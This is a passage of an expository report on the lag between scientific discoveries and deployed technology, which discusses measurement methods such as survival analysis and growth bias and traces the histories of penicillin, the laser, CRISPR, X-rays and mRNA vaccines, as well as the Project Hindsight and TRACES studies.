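# How long scientific discoveries take to become deployed technology, and whether AI would shorten the wait

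## What counts as a lag, and how the choice of dates and cases changes it

Scientific findings reach everyday use at very different speeds, and many never reach it. Economists, historians of technology and medical researchers have tried for decades to measure the wait, partly because it affects what research is worth. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) cites an estimate that the health gains alone from British heart disease research returned 13% a year on the money spent if they arrived after 10 years, and 6% if they took 25. A newer reason to measure the wait is that if AI greatly increases the number of discoveries, people may get new technology correspondingly sooner, or there may just be a longer queue of unused findings.

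A lag is the time between two events, and it has no meaning until both are specified. Morris and colleagues found 23 papers that quantified delays in medical research. Although a figure of 17 years recurred, they could compare few of the papers because researchers had chosen different start and end events.

### Four events and their dates

Four events matter most in measuring a lag. Discovery is the first published or dated finding that a later technology depends on. Invention is the first working version of a device, compound or method, which researchers often date by its patent application. First use is the first sale, regulatory approval or operational use outside research. Deployment is large-scale use in ordinary practice. For a new drug, these might be a paper showing that an enzyme drives a disease, the synthesis of a molecule that blocks the enzyme, the molecule's approval by a regulator,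 and its routine prescription by doctors.

Fagerberg (2003), in *Innovation*, defines invention as the first occurrence of an idea and innovation as its first commercialisation. By that definition, Leonardo da Vinci arguably invented the aeroplane, and the lag before anyone sold one was about four centuries because he had no suitable materials or engine. Dating the invention to the Wright brothers' working machine of 1903 removes nearly all of that lag.

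The choice of start date also changes the lag in careful modern work, though by less. *How long does biomedical research take?* (Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues, 2015) reconstructed the histories of seven medical and public health measures in Britain. It placed "discovery" rather late, when researchers had defined a treatment clearly enough to select it for testing. Counted from that point, the antipsychotic drug olanzapine took 20 years to reach national adoption. The full timeline for the drug, which begins with earlier research, covers 28 years.

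Smoking is their most striking case. It took 26 years to get from the first evidence linking smoking to ill health to a ban on television advertising, and 54 years to get to a widespread advertising ban. From the first evidence on passive smoking to widespread bans, it took 39 years. None of these figures is wrong, but a reader learns very little from one quoted without its dates.

Deployment is harder to date than the other three events, because the version of a technology that spreads is seldom the one that inventors first sold. Kline and Rosenberg, in *An Overview of Innovation* (1986), call it a serious mistake to treat an innovation as entering the economy on a precise date. In their example, generating a kilowatt-hour of electricity took 7 pounds of coal in 1910 and less than nine-tenths of a pound in the 1960s, yet most people could not name any of the improvements responsible. A researcher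 therefore has to pick a threshold for deployment, such as use by half of all eligible patients or adoption of a national policy, and the measured lag depends on that choice.

The word "lag" may also imply that somebody is to blame. Hanney and colleagues would prefer "elapsed time" for the whole interval and "lag" only for the avoidable part, since clinical trials take years for good reasons. Most of the literature uses "lag" for the whole interval, so a long lag does not show that anyone could have shortened it.

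### Why an average is not enough

Most lags tend to fall at the short end of the range, with a few that are much longer. If five technologies took 4, 6, 8, 12 and 70 years, their mean lag would be 20 years, longer than four of the five took. The median, or middle value, would be 8, and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the cases, would be 6 and 12. The median and quartiles give a fair idea of what to expect from a typical technology, while the mean mostly reflects the one that took 70 years.

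Real data look much the same. One row in Morris and colleagues' table measures the time from the first description of famous medical treatments to the highly cited papers that established them. The median is 24 years and the quartiles are 14 and 44, so the upper quartile is twice as far from the median as the lower one. Morris and colleagues complain that papers on lags seldom report such ranges. They also suspect that the longest lags are missed because citation indexes and human memory go back only so far, which would limit how high the published averages can be.

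### Backward tracing and forward cohorts

The choice of cases matters at least as much as the choice of dates. Suppose scientists make ten discoveries in the same year. Engineers put three of them to use, after 5, 15 and 30 years, and nobody ever uses the other seven.

A historian using backward tracing starts from the three successful technologies, looks up the research behind each one, and reports a median lag of 15 years. A second researcher uses a forward cohort, listing all ten discoveries at the outset and recording what becomes of them, and reports that 70% were never used. The ten discoveries have no median lag, because fewer than half were ever used. The second researcher can report only that a quarter of them had found a use by year 30.

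Both researchers calculated correctly, but they answered different questions. The historian measured how long discoveries take to be used, if they are used at all, while the forward researcher tracked what happens to new discoveries, including those that are never used. Using the historian's 15 years to predict what will happen to a new discovery introduces survivorship bias, because that figure leaves out the failures. There are probably many of them. Kline and Rosenberg note that the overwhelming majority of inventions on record at the US Patent Office never reached the market. All seven of the British cases that Hanney and colleagues chose ended in adoption, so their lags of 18 to 54 years don't show how often research fails to lead to adoption.

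The forward question is the relevant one for judging what a large increase in discoveries would do, because nobody can tell in advance which new findings will succeed as those three did.

### Studies that end before the story does

Forward cohorts have a different problem, because studies end before all the outcomes are known. If the researcher stops following the ten discoveries after 20 years, only two have been used, and the one that will take 30 years can't be told apart from the seven that will never be used. Statisticians call this censoring, meaning that the researcher knows only that the event had not happened by a certain date. Leaving out the unfinished cases makes the problem worse by understating the average lag. The two finished cases average 10 years, whereas the three that eventually succeed average nearly 17.

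Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event, keeps the unfinished cases and uses each for as long as anyone was watching it. Its usual tool here is the Kaplan–Meier method. Change the example a little, so that four of the seven unused discoveries are only ten years old when the study ends, while the researcher has watched the other three for forty years. The calculation then goes step by step:

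- At year 5 all ten discoveries are under observation and one finds a use, so nine-tenths remain unused.
- By year 15 the four young discoveries have left the count, and one of the remaining five finds a use. The unused share falls to 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%.
- At year 30 one of the remaining four finds a use. The unused share falls to 0.72 × 0.75, or 54%.

An estimated 46% of discoveries find a use within 30 years. A raw count would give 30%, because it treats four young discoveries as failures when they may still find a use. The 46% estimate assumes that young discoveries have the same prospects as older ones, which may not hold if science has changed. The method also can't produce estimates for periods beyond the longest observation.

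Correcting for censoring also cannot fix a backward study, because the unfinished cases are missing from its data altogether. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem truncation and distinguishes it from censoring. The paper is about epidemiology, but the same mathematics applies to the delay between discovery and use as to the delay between infection and symptoms. The error can be large. The paper cites an estimate from early 2020 that put the average incubation period of COVID-19 at 3.49 days before a correction for truncation and 4.69 days after it.

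### How growth makes lags look shorter

Backward tracing is subject to another distortion, which can occur even when no discoveries fail and no data are missing. Suppose every discovery finds a use, half of them after 5 years and half after 25. A researcher takes all the technologies that came into use this year and dates the discoveries behind them. If scientists make the same number of discoveries every year, the sample contains equal numbers of quick and slow cases, and the average lag is 15 years.

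If the number of discoveries grows by 10% a year, then for every 1,000 that scientists make this year, they made about 621 five years ago and only 92 twenty-five years ago. Half of each earlier group comes into use now, so the sample has about 310 discoveries with a five-year lag and 46 with a 25-year lag. The average lag in the sample drops to about 7.6 years, although no discovery has come into use any faster.

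| Yearly growth in discoveries | Share of this year's first uses with the 5-year lag | Average lag, looking backward |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 15.0 years |
| 5% | 73% | 10.5 years |
| 10% | 87% | 7.6 years |
| 20% | 97% | 5.5 years |

Epidemiologists know this effect well. In a growing outbreak, as *Estimation in emerging epidemics* explains, recently infected people far outnumber those infected long ago, so anyone who traces cases backward will find too many short intervals. The general rule appears in *Detecting changes in generation and serial intervals under varying pathogen biology*. Write f(τ) for the true distribution of lags of length τ, and r for the growth rate. The distribution that a backward observer sees is then

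b(τ) = e^(−rτ) f(τ) / ∫ e^(−rx) f(x) dx

The factor e^(−rτ) shrinks the weight of each lag according to its length, and the integral underneath only rescales the result so that the shares add up to one. (Growth of 10% a year corresponds to an r of about 0.095.)

The same factor appears within science. Yin and Wang (2017), in *The Time Dimension of Science*, studied the age of citations, measured either backward, from a paper to its references, or forward, from a paper to the later work that cites it. Of 17 earlier studies that fitted a curve to the backward ages, 12 found that an exponential decay or a variant of it fit best. Yin and Wang showed that much of this decay came from the growth of science, which leaves fewer old papers than new ones to cite. After they corrected for growth, citation ages in both directions followed a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve with a long tail of high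 values.

Someone tracing technologies back to their discoveries can make a similar correction, but only if they know how many discoveries scientists made in each earlier year, and for most technologies no such count exists. Partly for this reason, Charniga and colleagues recommend analysing delays forward where possible. If AI caused a sudden surge in discoveries, the first to reach use would be the quick ones, because the slow ones could not have arrived yet. Observers looking backward would see lags fall sharply, whether or not deployment had sped up.

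### Why the path is not a line

All of these calculations treat a discovery as a single item that moves towards use. They rest on what scholars call the linear model of innovation, in which basic research leads to applied research, which leads to development. Godin (2013), in *Invention, Diffusion and Linear Models of Innovation*, describes a related sequence, in which diffusion follows invention, and traces it to a dispute among anthropologists over whether societies invent things themselves or borrow them from their neighbours.

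Almost nobody who studies innovation closely thinks that it works this way. Technology also contributes to science. Brooks (1994), in *The relationship between science and technology*, points out that much of the basic science around the transistor came after the invention, and that a technology-driven investigation at Bell Laboratories led to the 1965 discovery of the background radiation left over from the Big Bang. Kline and Rosenberg observe that the bicycle had been around for a century without an acceptable theory of why a bicycle with a rider stays up. They add that engineers draw on the whole stock of existing knowledge, and rarely on last year's results alone, so one product rests on many findings of different ages. Stages can also overlap. In the British work on screening for aneurysms, a community study began in 1984 and reported in 1991, but the next trial started in 1989, so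 Hanney and colleagues counted that step as five years rather than seven. A finding can also go unused for non-scientific reasons. Chemists had largely finished the basic research for synthetic rubber before the First World War, but the material became economically important only when the Second World War cut off the supply of cheap natural rubber.

The linear model still has defenders. *In defence of the linear model* (2010), an essay by Balconi, Brusoni and Orsenigo, accepts some of the criticisms but argues that many others rest on loose interpretations of the model. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that research translation is messy and iterative, but consider a line of common steps good enough for working out where the time goes. That seems fair, as long as whoever measures the lag admits to having chosen which finding counts as the start, a choice that is open to dispute in the case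 of penicillin.

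## Penicillin, the laser and CRISPR: three histories stage by stage

### Penicillin's idle decade

The American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin* starts the story on 3 September 1928, when the bacteriologist Alexander Fleming returned from holiday to St Mary's Hospital in London and found a mould on one of his culture dishes. Colonies of staphylococci, bacteria that cause many boils and abscesses, were dissolving near it.

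Fleming's observation is a better starting point for penicillin than Joseph Lister's earlier work, because the people who eventually made the drug worked from Fleming's paper and his mould. Lister, a surgeon, reportedly treated wounds with fluid from a *Penicillium* mould in 1877. But Wainwright and Swan (1986), in *C.G. Paine and the Earliest Surviving Clinical Records of Penicillin Therapy*, point out that he left no adequate records, and that scientists at the time used the name of his mould for almost any green *Penicillium*.

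Fleming (1929), in *On the Antibacterial Action of Cultures of a Penicillium*, reported that broth in which the mould had grown could stop staphylococci growing even when diluted 800 times, and that it harmed a rabbit no more than plain broth did. He suggested applying it to infected areas or injecting it into them. His full title, though, mentions only a laboratory use, isolating a bacillus that doctors then associated with influenza. Penicillin helped by killing the other bacteria that usually crowded the bacillus out.

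The first obstacle was chemical. At room temperature the broth lost most of its power within two weeks, and neither Fleming's assistants nor the biochemist Harold Raistrick managed to purify the active substance. In his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin*, Fleming (1945) explained that his group were bacteriologists with no training as chemists. He also had trouble finding suitable patients, and when one turned up he generally had no penicillin to give.

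The second obstacle was that few people were interested. Gaynes (2017), in *The Discovery of Penicillin*, writes that an arsenic compound for syphilis had raised doctors' hopes in 1910 that chemists would find drugs for other bacterial infections, but that 20 years later they had found none. Fleming may have lost confidence too. Wainwright, in *Besredka's "Antivirus" in Relation to Fleming's Initial Views*, argues that by 1931 Fleming had come to see penicillin as a form of "antivirus", a fashionable treatment for bacterial infections that used spent culture broth, and that this turned him away from penicillin's promise as a drug.

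Yet penicillin had already cured patients in Sheffield. Cecil Paine, a young hospital pathologist there and a former student of Fleming's, grew the mould in meat broth and tried the crude liquid on eight patients in 1930 and 1931. It failed on three with infected beards but cleared up four of the five eye infections. One of the four was a baby who had been in hospital for three months with gonorrhoea in both eyes. According to the ward notes, treatment with "pinicillin" began on 25 November 1930, and both eyes were clean a week later. Another, a miner with a stone fragment lodged in his eye, recovered full vision.

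Paine never published any of this, and in old age he called himself "a poor fool who didn't see the obvious". His cultures kept losing strength, and in 1931 he changed jobs and began researching childbed fever. By his own account, he described the results in about 1932 to Howard Florey, Sheffield's new professor of pathology, who took no obvious notice. Florey later led the team that turned penicillin into a drug.

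The wait may have been avoidable. Penicillin was unstable, but doctors in the 1940s who could not get it in purified form got round this by treating patients with crude mould broth. One doctor in Bradford sprayed the broth on 14 patients with the beard infection that Paine had failed to cure. According to Wainwright and Swan, 12 were cured, half of them after a relapse, and the other two improved.

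A yeast company in Delft, in the occupied Netherlands, provides an even better test. According to Gaynes, it set out to make penicillin in 1943 with Fleming's 1929 paper as its only guide. It received a collection of moulds in January 1944 and by July was producing the drug in milk bottles. A Swiss journal article that reached the company that summer helped with the extraction. The company was selling penicillin in January 1946.

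The doctors and the Dutch company had a large advantage over Fleming and Paine because they knew that penicillin was worth the trouble, a point Wainwright and Swan make about the doctors. Fleming could have learned this from a simple experiment. Ernst Chain, the biochemist who later purified the drug, pointed out that Fleming could have injected the crude broth into infected mice. Chain thought the idea hadn't occurred to him. So chemistry explains only part of the idle decade, and low expectations probably explain much of the rest.

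Those expectations changed after 1935, when French scientists identified the active part of Prontosil, a German drug that cured some bacterial infections. Within two years, several related "sulfa" drugs were on the market. Fleming credited the sulfa drugs with changing doctors' minds, and also gave some credit to the discovery of gramicidin, an antibacterial substance made by bacteria.

### From a working drug to a pharmacy counter

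Florey began serious work on penicillin with Chain at Oxford in 1939. They needed up to 500 litres of mould fluid a week, and at first grew the mould in baths, bedpans, milk churns and food tins. Their colleague Norman Heatley found a way to purify the drug, which Fleming's assistants had failed to do. Penicillin passes from acidic water into certain solvents, and from those solvents back into roughly neutral water, leaving many impurities behind. But acid also destroys penicillin, so Heatley built an apparatus that acidified the fluid only seconds before the solvent took up the drug.

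On 25 May 1940 the team infected eight mice with streptococci and gave penicillin to four of them. By the next morning only the four treated mice were alive.

The first patient Abraham, Chain and colleagues treated with penicillin was a 43-year-old policeman who had abscesses across his face and scalp and had already lost an eye. *Further Observations on Penicillin* (Abraham, Chain and colleagues, 1941) describes his case day by day. Treatment started on 12 February 1941, and he was strikingly better within 24 hours. The team extracted penicillin from his urine and gave it to him again, but they ran out on 17 February. His condition was stable for ten days, but he then relapsed, and he died on 15 March. With more experience, the team judged that they had given him too little penicillin for too short a time. The next patient's first five doses also came from the policeman's urine.

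From then on, the main obstacle was the shortage of penicillin. British chemical firms were busy with the war, so Florey and Heatley went to the United States. They reached a government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, on 14 July 1941, and the USDA Agricultural Research Service's *Penicillin* records that work began the next day.

The Peoria scientists had several problems to solve:

- **Food for the mould.** Adding corn-steep liquor, a by-product of the local maize industry, raised the yield tenfold.
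- **Space.** The Oxford mould grew only on the surface of shallow trays. Deep tanks would hold far more, but in them Florey's strain made only traces of penicillin. After a worldwide search the best replacement came from a mouldy melon in a Peoria market, and researchers elsewhere improved it with X-rays and ultraviolet light.
- **Air.** The mould needs oxygen, and pumping air through a tank of corn-steep liquor filled it with foam until the drug company Squibb found an additive that prevented it.
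- **Losses.** Purification could destroy as much as two-thirds of the penicillin in a batch.

Progress was slow at first. At the end of 1942, nearly 18 months after Heatley arrived in Peoria, the United States had enough penicillin for fewer than 100 patients. Firms had reason to hesitate over building fermentation plants, which could become worthless if a chemist found a way to synthesise the drug.

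The American government took over much of that risk. It let competing companies share their results, and in 1943 the War Production Board considered more than 175 firms, picked 21 and gave them priority for building materials. The government also spent $7.6 million on six plants, which it sold to their operators after the war for less than half that. Pfizer opened the first large deep-tank factory, in Brooklyn, on 1 March 1944. The American Chemical Society puts American penicillin output at 21 billion units in 1943, 1,663 billion in 1944 and more than 6,800 billion in 1945.

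American pharmacies began selling penicillin through normal channels on 15 March 1945, and British ones on 1 June 1946. A quantity of the drug that cost $20 in 1943 cost less than ten cents in 1949.

Just over 12 years passed between Fleming's dish and the policeman's first injection, and about four more before an American could buy the drug in a pharmacy. Manufacturing therefore accounts for roughly a quarter of the total delay. Dividing the delay this way is a little artificial, since much of the work in Peoria was research. The four years would surely have been longer in peacetime. Fleming, who toured the American factories in 1945, said the war had allowed production to go on "regardless of cost".

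### One laser, many lags

The laser took even longer to appear, and its uses then arrived decades apart. In 1917 Albert Einstein published the theory of stimulated emission, in which light passing an excited atom prompts it to release more light of the same kind. Repeated many times, this process would amplify a beam. In ordinary matter, however, unexcited atoms outnumber excited ones and absorb more light than the excited ones add. To build an amplifier, someone had to make the excited atoms outnumber the unexcited ones, and for decades few physicists saw a reason to try.

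Radar work during the Second World War gave many physicists microwave equipment and the skill to use it, which supplied much of what had been missing. In 1954 Charles Townes, who had worked on radar, and two colleagues at Columbia University built the first maser, a device that does with microwaves what a laser does with light. They used an electric field to separate excited ammonia molecules from the rest, then sent the excited ones into a metal box where the microwaves built up.

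Light was harder, because its waves are thousands of times shorter than microwaves and nobody could make a useful box on that scale. In December 1958 Townes and Arthur Schawlow published a design that replaced the box with two facing mirrors. Several laboratories raced to build a laser, and Theodore Maiman of Hughes Research Laboratories was first, on 16 May 1960, using a small ruby rod and a photographic flash lamp. Others had dismissed ruby as too inefficient because of an earlier measurement, which Maiman had checked and found to be wrong.

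A practical design for the laser came 41 years after Einstein's theory, and a working device followed 17 months later. Its applications then took different lengths of time to develop.

**Eye surgery** came first. Late in 1961, about a year and a half after Maiman's demonstration, doctors in New York used a ruby laser to destroy a tumour on a patient's retina. Eye surgeons were already treating retinas with intense light from lamps, so they had a use for a better light source. Laser surgery to correct short sight took longer because it needed an ultraviolet laser that could shave the cornea without burning it, and then years of trials. American regulators first approved it in 1995.

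**Barcode scanning** is an older idea than the laser. Norman Woodland and Bernard Silver received a patent on a barcode in 1952. Lasers later provided a beam bright and narrow enough to read barcodes quickly. Shops also needed affordable computers and an agreed code, because food companies had little reason to print barcodes until shops had scanners, and shops had little reason to buy scanners until products carried barcodes. The American grocery industry settled on a code in 1973, and on 26 June 1974 a cashier in Troy, Ohio, scanned a pack of chewing gum.

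**Optical fibre** had to wait for better glass. In the early 1960s even good glass fibre absorbed nearly all the light within a short distance. Charles Kao and George Hockham argued in 1966 that impurities caused this loss, and that telephone companies could use a fibre that still delivered 1% of the light after a kilometre. The glassmaker Corning produced one in 1970. In the same year researchers ran tiny semiconductor lasers continuously at room temperature. American telephone companies began carrying customers' calls by fibre in 1977, and the first fibre cable across the Atlantic opened in 1988.

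**The compact disc** went on sale in Japan in October 1982. It used the same family of semiconductor lasers, which by then were cheap enough for a home appliance. It also needed chips that could correct reading errors, a format that Philips and Sony agreed on, and record companies willing to issue music on it.

The lag from Maiman's device was about 1 year for retinal surgery, 14 for barcodes, 17 for telephone calls through fibre, 22 for the compact disc and 35 for the correction of short sight, so the laser has no single lag. Nearly everything else needed for retinal surgery already existed, while the other uses had to wait for glass, chips, standards or evidence of safety.

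The same reasoning applies to an example from the chemist Ben Feringa. *Basic research to world-changing applications can take 6 months* (Roberts, 2019) reports his remark that the science behind smartphones dates from the 1940s and 1950s, with the discovery of transistors and liquid display materials, and that the phones took another 50 years. That is the lag to one late product that also needed many other inventions, whereas transistors were in hearing aids and radios by the mid-1950s.

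### CRISPR: fast in the laboratory, slower in the clinic

In 1987 Yoshizumi Ishino and colleagues at Osaka University were studying a gene in the gut bacterium *E. coli* when they noticed a short stretch of DNA that repeated several times at regular intervals. They reported that they did not know what it was for. Biologists later named such repeats CRISPR.

It took 20 years to find out what the DNA repeats now called CRISPR did. Reading DNA was slow and expensive, so researchers had few other microbes to compare. In the 1990s Francisco Mojica, a Spanish microbiologist, found similar repeats in very different species, which suggested that they did something important. By 2005 the public databases had grown enough for Mojica and two other groups to notice that the DNA between the repeats often matched the DNA of viruses. In 2007 scientists at Danisco, a food company that wanted to keep viruses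 out of its yoghurt cultures, proved that CRISPR was an immune system. They showed that bacteria that survived a virus had copied pieces of its DNA between their repeats, and that adding or removing those pieces changed the bacteria's resistance.

The next step was much faster. In June 2012 a team led by Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna showed that a bacterial protein, Cas9, cuts DNA wherever it matches a short guide molecule, and that researchers can choose where it cuts by changing the guide. In January 2013 several groups reported using the method to edit human cells. Researchers had already learned from older, clumsier gene-editing tools how to get a DNA-cutting protein into a cell and how the cell repairs the cut. With Cas9, they needed only a new guide to change the target, and guides are cheap to order.

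CRISPR became an everyday research tool almost at once. Roberts quotes Charpentier as saying that scientists applied the technology within six months "to edit genes in every cell and organism". But Britain did not approve the first CRISPR therapy, Casgevy, until 16 November 2023, more than 11 years after the 2012 paper. The United States followed in December.

Casgevy treats sickle cell disease and beta thalassaemia, two inherited disorders of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. It restarts production of fetal haemoglobin, which the body normally stops making after birth. The idea depended on separate research that in 2008 identified the gene that turns this production off. Doctors treated the first trial patients in 2019 and then had to follow them long enough to see whether their attacks of severe pain, or their need for transfusions, had ended.

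Use spread slowly after approval. A hospital has to collect a patient's blood stem cells and send them to a factory for editing. The patient then has chemotherapy to clear the bone marrow and spends weeks in hospital after the cells go back in. The American list price is $2.2 million. By the autumn of 2025, nearly two years after the first approval, the manufacturer Vertex had reported only a few dozen infusions outside trials. In this report's terms, CRISPR medicine had reached first use but was still far from deployment.

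A single case suggested that some of these steps could take less time. Doctors in Philadelphia were treating a baby boy, KJ Muldoon, whose liver could not clear ammonia from his blood because of a rare mutation. Within about six months, they and their collaborators designed, tested and manufactured a gene editor for his mutation, and he received his first dose in February 2025. The doctors infused it into his bloodstream in tiny fat particles, so he did not need chemotherapy or have to have his cells processed in a factory. He improved, but his doctors did not call him cured.

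No company could run a conventional trial of a drug made for one child. In November 2025 two leaders of the US Food and Drug Administration, Vinay Prasad and Martin Makary, proposed a "plausible mechanism" pathway for such treatments. The agency could approve a method after it succeeded in several consecutive patients, if doctors knew the biological cause of the disease and could show that the treatment had acted on it. If regulators treat most of the gene editor as already tested and focus on the new guide RNA, later treatments might take much less than six months. One boy's recovery is little evidence of how often such treatments would work, and many organs are harder to reach than the liver.

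### The same histories from different starting points

The three technologies can seem to have developed quickly or slowly, depending on which events a historian picks. The lags below are differences between calendar years, so they can be off by nearly a year.

| Technology | Counted from | Lag to an early milestone | Lag to a later one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin | Fleming's observation, 1928 | 13 years to the first Oxford patient, 1941 | 17 years to sale in US pharmacies, 1945 |
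| Penicillin | Purified drug protects mice, 1940 | 1 year | 5 years |
| Laser | Einstein's theory, 1917 | 44 years to retinal surgery, 1961 | 65 years to the compact disc, 1982 |
| Laser | Schawlow and Townes's design, 1958 | 3 years | 24 years |
| Laser | Maiman's device, 1960 | 1 year | 22 years |
| CRISPR | Repeats reported, 1987 | 26 years to editing human cells, 2013 | 36 years to an approved therapy, 2023 |
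| CRISPR | Bacterial immunity shown, 2007 | 6 years | 16 years |
| CRISPR | Programmable cutting, 2012 | 1 year | 11 years |

Every start date is defensible, but all three technologies took more than a decade to reach the early milestone if we count from the earliest dates, and about a year if we count from the latest. The milestones also differ in kind, so comparing the technologies within a column doesn't give a fair ranking. For example, editing cells in a dish is still research, while retinal surgery treated a patient.

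The best start date for estimating the effect of faster discovery depends on which kind of discovery speeds up. If scientists made more findings like the 1987 repeats, whose purpose nobody knew at the time, the top row for each technology would be the better guide. The bottom row would be better if they made more findings like those in the 2012 paper, after which other laboratories knew what to do next.

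### Why X-rays and COVID-19 vaccines arrived so quickly

Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in Germany on 8 November 1895 and announced them at the end of December. By February 1896, doctors in several countries were using them to examine broken bones and find needles and bullets in the body. Few technologies have gone from discovery to first use faster. Physics laboratories already had the glass tubes and high-voltage coils that produce the rays, so physicists could repeat the experiment within days of reading the announcement. Surgeons also didn't need statistics to be persuaded, because they could see the bones of a hand in a photograph.

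X-rays came into use quickly partly because their developers skipped work that a modern developer would have to do. No regulator had to approve them, and nobody had tested whether they were safe. Many early operators suffered burns, and some developed cancer. Clarence Dally, who worked on X-rays for Thomas Edison, died in 1904 after surgeons had amputated both his arms.

The COVID-19 vaccines went through large trials. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus around 10 January 2020, and on 2 December Britain authorised the vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech, the first based on messenger RNA (mRNA). mRNA vaccines carry genetic instructions that the body's cells use to make a harmless piece of the virus, which the immune system learns to recognise.

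Less than 11 months is correct for that vaccine, but the method was decades old. In 1990 researchers had injected mRNA into mice and found that their muscles made the protein it encoded. Injected mRNA also caused inflammation, and in 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed how to reduce this by altering one of its chemical building blocks. Other groups developed the fat particles that protect mRNA on its way into cells, and researchers studying related coronaviruses had worked out which viral protein to use and how to hold it in the right shape. The vaccine came 15 years after Karikó and Weissman's paper and 30 years after the mouse experiment.

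Penicillin after 1941 and the COVID-19 vaccines were both developed through crash programmes, in which governments spend heavily to shorten a wait. In both cases the American government paid for manufacturing capacity before anyone knew whether it would be useful, and pushed suppliers to prioritise the work. The vaccine developers also overlapped stages that companies normally complete one after another, because a delay would have done more harm than a wasted factory. High infection rates also helped, because they allowed trials with tens of thousands of volunteers to produce an answer within months.

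Neither programme did much to shorten the earlier part of the wait. The money for penicillin came after the Oxford team had treated patients, and the money for the vaccines came after three decades of work on mRNA. A crash programme might have saved years during penicillin's idle decade, but hardly anyone thought there was anything to speed up.

Money and urgency don't always shorten the wait, either. In April 1984 the American health secretary, Margaret Heckler, announced that scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS and hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Forty years and billions of dollars later, no regulator had approved one. The virus mutates quickly and hides inside immune cells, and researchers had no proven method that extra funding could have scaled up. Crash programmes seem to shorten lags when the remaining work is mostly manufacturing and testing,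 but they seem much less reliable when a scientific problem is still unsolved.

### What a case history can establish

Histories like these can show where the time went. A single figure of 17 years for penicillin would hide the difference between a decade of neglect and four years of hurried engineering, and anyone trying to shorten a similar wait would need to know which they were facing. A detailed history can sometimes also test an explanation. The Delft company's success, which an average would leave out, is evidence that Fleming's paper contained enough to get started.

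Retellings introduce errors, so the details need checking. The American Chemical Society says the Oxford policeman died a few days after the penicillin ran out, but the case notes show he lived for nearly four more weeks. Gaynes dates the first mouse experiment to 1939 instead of 1940, which would lengthen the gap between that experiment and the first patient from nine months to 21.

Even with perfect dates, case histories can't establish how long discoveries usually take to become technology, because people tend to choose discoveries that succeeded, a form of survivorship bias. Few would choose lysozyme, which Fleming discovered in 1922, six years before penicillin. It is a substance in tears and egg white that dissolves some bacteria within minutes, and he studied it with much the same technique as penicillin. But it worked best on bacteria that don't infect people, and in his 1945 Nobel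 lecture Fleming said it still had no prominent use in treatment.

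## Tracing finished products back to their research, and asking firms

Researchers can go beyond single histories by tracing many technologies under the same rules and counting what they find. The American government paid for three such studies between 1965 and 1973. All three started from technologies that worked, so they share the survivorship bias of the famous stories, but the researchers wrote down what counted as an event and how to date it. Other researchers used the simpler method of asking companies.

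### Project Hindsight

The US Defense Department spent up to $10 billion on research in science and technology between 1945 and 1963, and wanted to know whether that research had improved its weapons. *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), the final report of the study that followed, covers 20 systems, mostly missiles, torpedoes and mines, but also a howitzer, a radar, a cargo plane and a navigation satellite.

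Teams of experienced scientists and engineers compared each system with the older one it replaced to find what was new. They asked the people who had used each new idea where it came from, then asked whoever those people named, and so on until they reached the originator. Each advance they found along the way was a "research or exploratory development event", meaning a new idea together with the first work showing it was feasible. Events had to be short so that each had a date, a funder and a group of people who could describe it.

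The teams documented 710 events, perhaps a third to a half of what a more exhaustive search would have found. They classed 91% as technology, such as a new material, component or manufacturing method, and 9% as science. Even the scientists were nearly always working on a problem they knew somebody had. Extending knowledge was the main motive in about 2% of the science events, or one or two events in all.

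Basic research on an assigned problem took about nine years from conception to enter the development of a weapon, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. Both figures cover only the time until the research entered development, so the wait for a weapon in service was longer.

Much of the research came after the decision to build the weapon, including 41% of events for the Lance missile and 60% for Minuteman II. In at least three projects, including Lance and the C-141 cargo plane, officials had been assured beforehand that the necessary knowledge already existed. The engineers had extrapolated from past experience, and where they had been too optimistic, more research was needed. The Air Force's contractor began developing the C-141 in April 1961 and the plane entered service in October 1964, so any finding made in between and used in the first aircraft reached first use within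 three and a half years. Findings probably reached use this quickly because a customer was already waiting for them.

The teams also found that no single discovery explained much of the improvement in a weapon. A better howitzer took five to seven events, the step from Minuteman I to Minuteman II took about 50, and one naval mine took more than 100. *Project Hindsight*, an earlier paper by two of the project's leaders, Sherwin and Isenson, reported that only 10% of the innovations in the newer systems existed when engineers designed the older ones, 10 to 20 years before. Each of the more than 100 findings behind the mine had its own lag, and the designers had to wait for the last essential finding, however old the others were.

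### How far the teams looked back

The small share for science depends heavily on how far back the teams looked. If the older weapon had used a cruder form of some technology, they traced that technology only as far back as the older weapon's development, generally after 1945. They traced entirely new technology back to about 1945, and accepted some scientific events from as early as 1935. Most of the physics and chemistry behind the weapons predated 1935, so these cutoffs excluded it.

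The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering acknowledged this in its report, which warns that Hindsight cannot support valid conclusions about the long-term value of undirected research. The report points out that people could hardly have invented the transistor without knowing wave mechanics or the theory of electrons in solids. It also suggests that science reached the weapons mainly through the engineers' education and handbooks, which a search for recent events would miss.

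Within its limits, the method seems to have been fairly reliable. Two teams separately studied the Mark 46 torpedo. One investigated almost 40% more events than the other, and its list included about 90% of the other team's events. The teams also found much the same breakdown by funder, cost and type of laboratory. Bias from uneven reporting was harder to remove. The team studying Minuteman II found that companies were happy to report their own contributions, but government laboratories often lacked the time, records or motive to do so.

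Hindsight did not investigate unused research, on the grounds that failure was too hard to define. The Navaho missile, for example, never became operational, but it was one of the most prolific sources of technology for the weapons that did. A study that followed missile projects forward from their start would have recorded Navaho as a failure.

### The reply from the National Science Foundation

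Hindsight's early results were awkward for the National Science Foundation, which pays for a great deal of research that has no particular application in mind. It commissioned a study from a research institute in Chicago. The National Science Foundation's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) followed five innovations back through their scientific and technical history:

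- magnetic ferrites, ceramic materials that early computers used for memory
- the videotape recorder
- the contraceptive pill
- the electron microscope
- matrix isolation, a way of studying short-lived molecules by trapping them in a frozen gas

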